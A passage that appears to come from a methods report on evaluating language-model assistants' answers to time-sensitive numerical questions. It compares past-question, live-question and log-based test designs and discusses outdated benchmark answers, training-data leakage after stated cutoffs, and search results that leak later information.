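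They also tested eight models, most of them small, from 2023 and 2024. The models gave up-to-date answers that the benchmark marked wrong on 8 to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the model and the question set. On TriviaQA, the oldest of the five sets, the benchmark marked 38% of GPT-4o-mini's up-to-date answers wrong.

The 64% figure for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, is probably too high. GPT-4o-mini matched the current answer on 78% of those questions, and on 17% it matched the current answer but contradicted the stored one. If both percentages come from the same run, it matched both answers on the other 61%, so at most 39% of the stored answers can have been outdated. The figures for BoolQ and Natural Questions (24%) are also identical to one model's accuracy on those two sets, which suggests a copying error. The figures for the other three sets range from 28% to 37%,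 but they may also include some search errors, because only about 90% of the current answers in a sample of 105 passed a manual check.

Every question in an audit of dated numbers is time-sensitive. If a question gives an explicit date and names the data vintage, its correct answer stays the same, but the tester has to look up the answer to a question about "the current population" again for every query date.

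### Past questions, live questions and logs

A tester can ask an assistant about values that are already public, ask about future values and wait for them to be known, or examine answers the assistant has given its users.

| Design | What it can show | Memorised answers | Search access | Model updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past questions | Coverage at many ages within days | The model may have learned the true value | Search may return pages from after the question's date | A newer version may have learned the answers |
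| Live questions | Coverage for values that nobody knew yet | No effect on the true value | Results depend on the search service and the day | Users may have a new model before the results arrive |
| Logs | The questions users ask and the ranges they get | Some questions are about values the model has learned | Some answers come from a search and others from memory | Several versions may appear in one log |

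The fastest way to test a model's ranges is to ask about dates that fall after its training cutoff but have already passed. In December 2026, a tester can ask a model with a January 2026 cutoff for the unemployment rate in March, June and September, and score its ranges immediately. The tester can run the same test on a model from 2024 to see how ranges hold up when the model's values are two years old.

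A model's training data may include values published after its stated cutoff. GPT-4o has an official cutoff of October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told it that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. It may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed a possible visit. Only values published after the model's release are certain to be missing from its training data.

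A tester who has to use earlier values can ask the model what it remembers. The prompt in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) asks whether the model recognises an event and requires details it could know only from memory. Such checks will probably miss some cases, because recall is often partial. In one example from *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a model knew which song had reached number one but not exactly when.

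The tester also needs a baseline for how well a model can score without having memorised the outcomes. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) asked models about past GDP outcomes, giving them only a date. Models trained only on text from before those outcomes scored up to 0.64, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, because they had learned which periods tend to have strong growth. Counting everything above 0.5 as memory would therefore exaggerate how much a model had memorised.

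Past questions are a much less reliable test when the assistant can search the web. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched for evidence on about 390 past questions and used date filters to exclude later pages. On Google, at least one page still contained important later information for 71% of the questions, and a page gave the answer for 41%. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. Some sites had updated an old page without changing its date, and others showed new headlines beside an old article. An assistant that found such a page could give a very narrow range that was also correct, and the tester would overrate the assistant.

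The remedy is to save the search results while the answer is still unknown. Every two days, Tao and colleagues recorded what four search services returned for 150 open questions, and they later gave the saved results to several models. When they repeated the searches after the outcomes were known, the new results effectively revealed the answer for up to 92% of the questions, despite date filters. The models' accuracy also depended more on the search service than on which model was used, so an audit should name the service. Their questions have yes/no answers, but the method would also work for ranges.

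Live questions avoid most of these problems, and Paleka and colleagues call them the gold standard. LiveMacroEval, the test with unpublished US indicators, used this design. In *Evolving with Open Worlds*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) write new questions every day from 125 news websites and get the answers the next day. They score numerical questions with a weighted interval score, which combines ranges at several confidence levels. But a one-day test can't show how ranges hold up after 18 months. Testing that takes 18 months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

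A tester can ask a model today for the population in July 2027 and save the range it gives. But a user in 2027 will ask for the current population, and the model may answer as if asked about an earlier date. To test that question, the tester has to keep access to the same model version and ask it in 2027, with the date in the prompt.

Logs are the only test design that shows the real mix of questions and ages of figures, and how often the assistant gives a range without being told to. Many of these ranges will have no stated confidence level, so the tester can measure how often they contain the true value but can't call them overconfident. Each entry should record the model version, the date and whether the assistant searched. Without these details, a tester could mistake the effect of a new model or search tool for an improvement in how the assistant handles old figures.

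Popular questions can dominate a log. If a thousand users ask for the same share price on the same day, the answers they get will mostly be right or wrong together, so the tester should treat those answers as one group.
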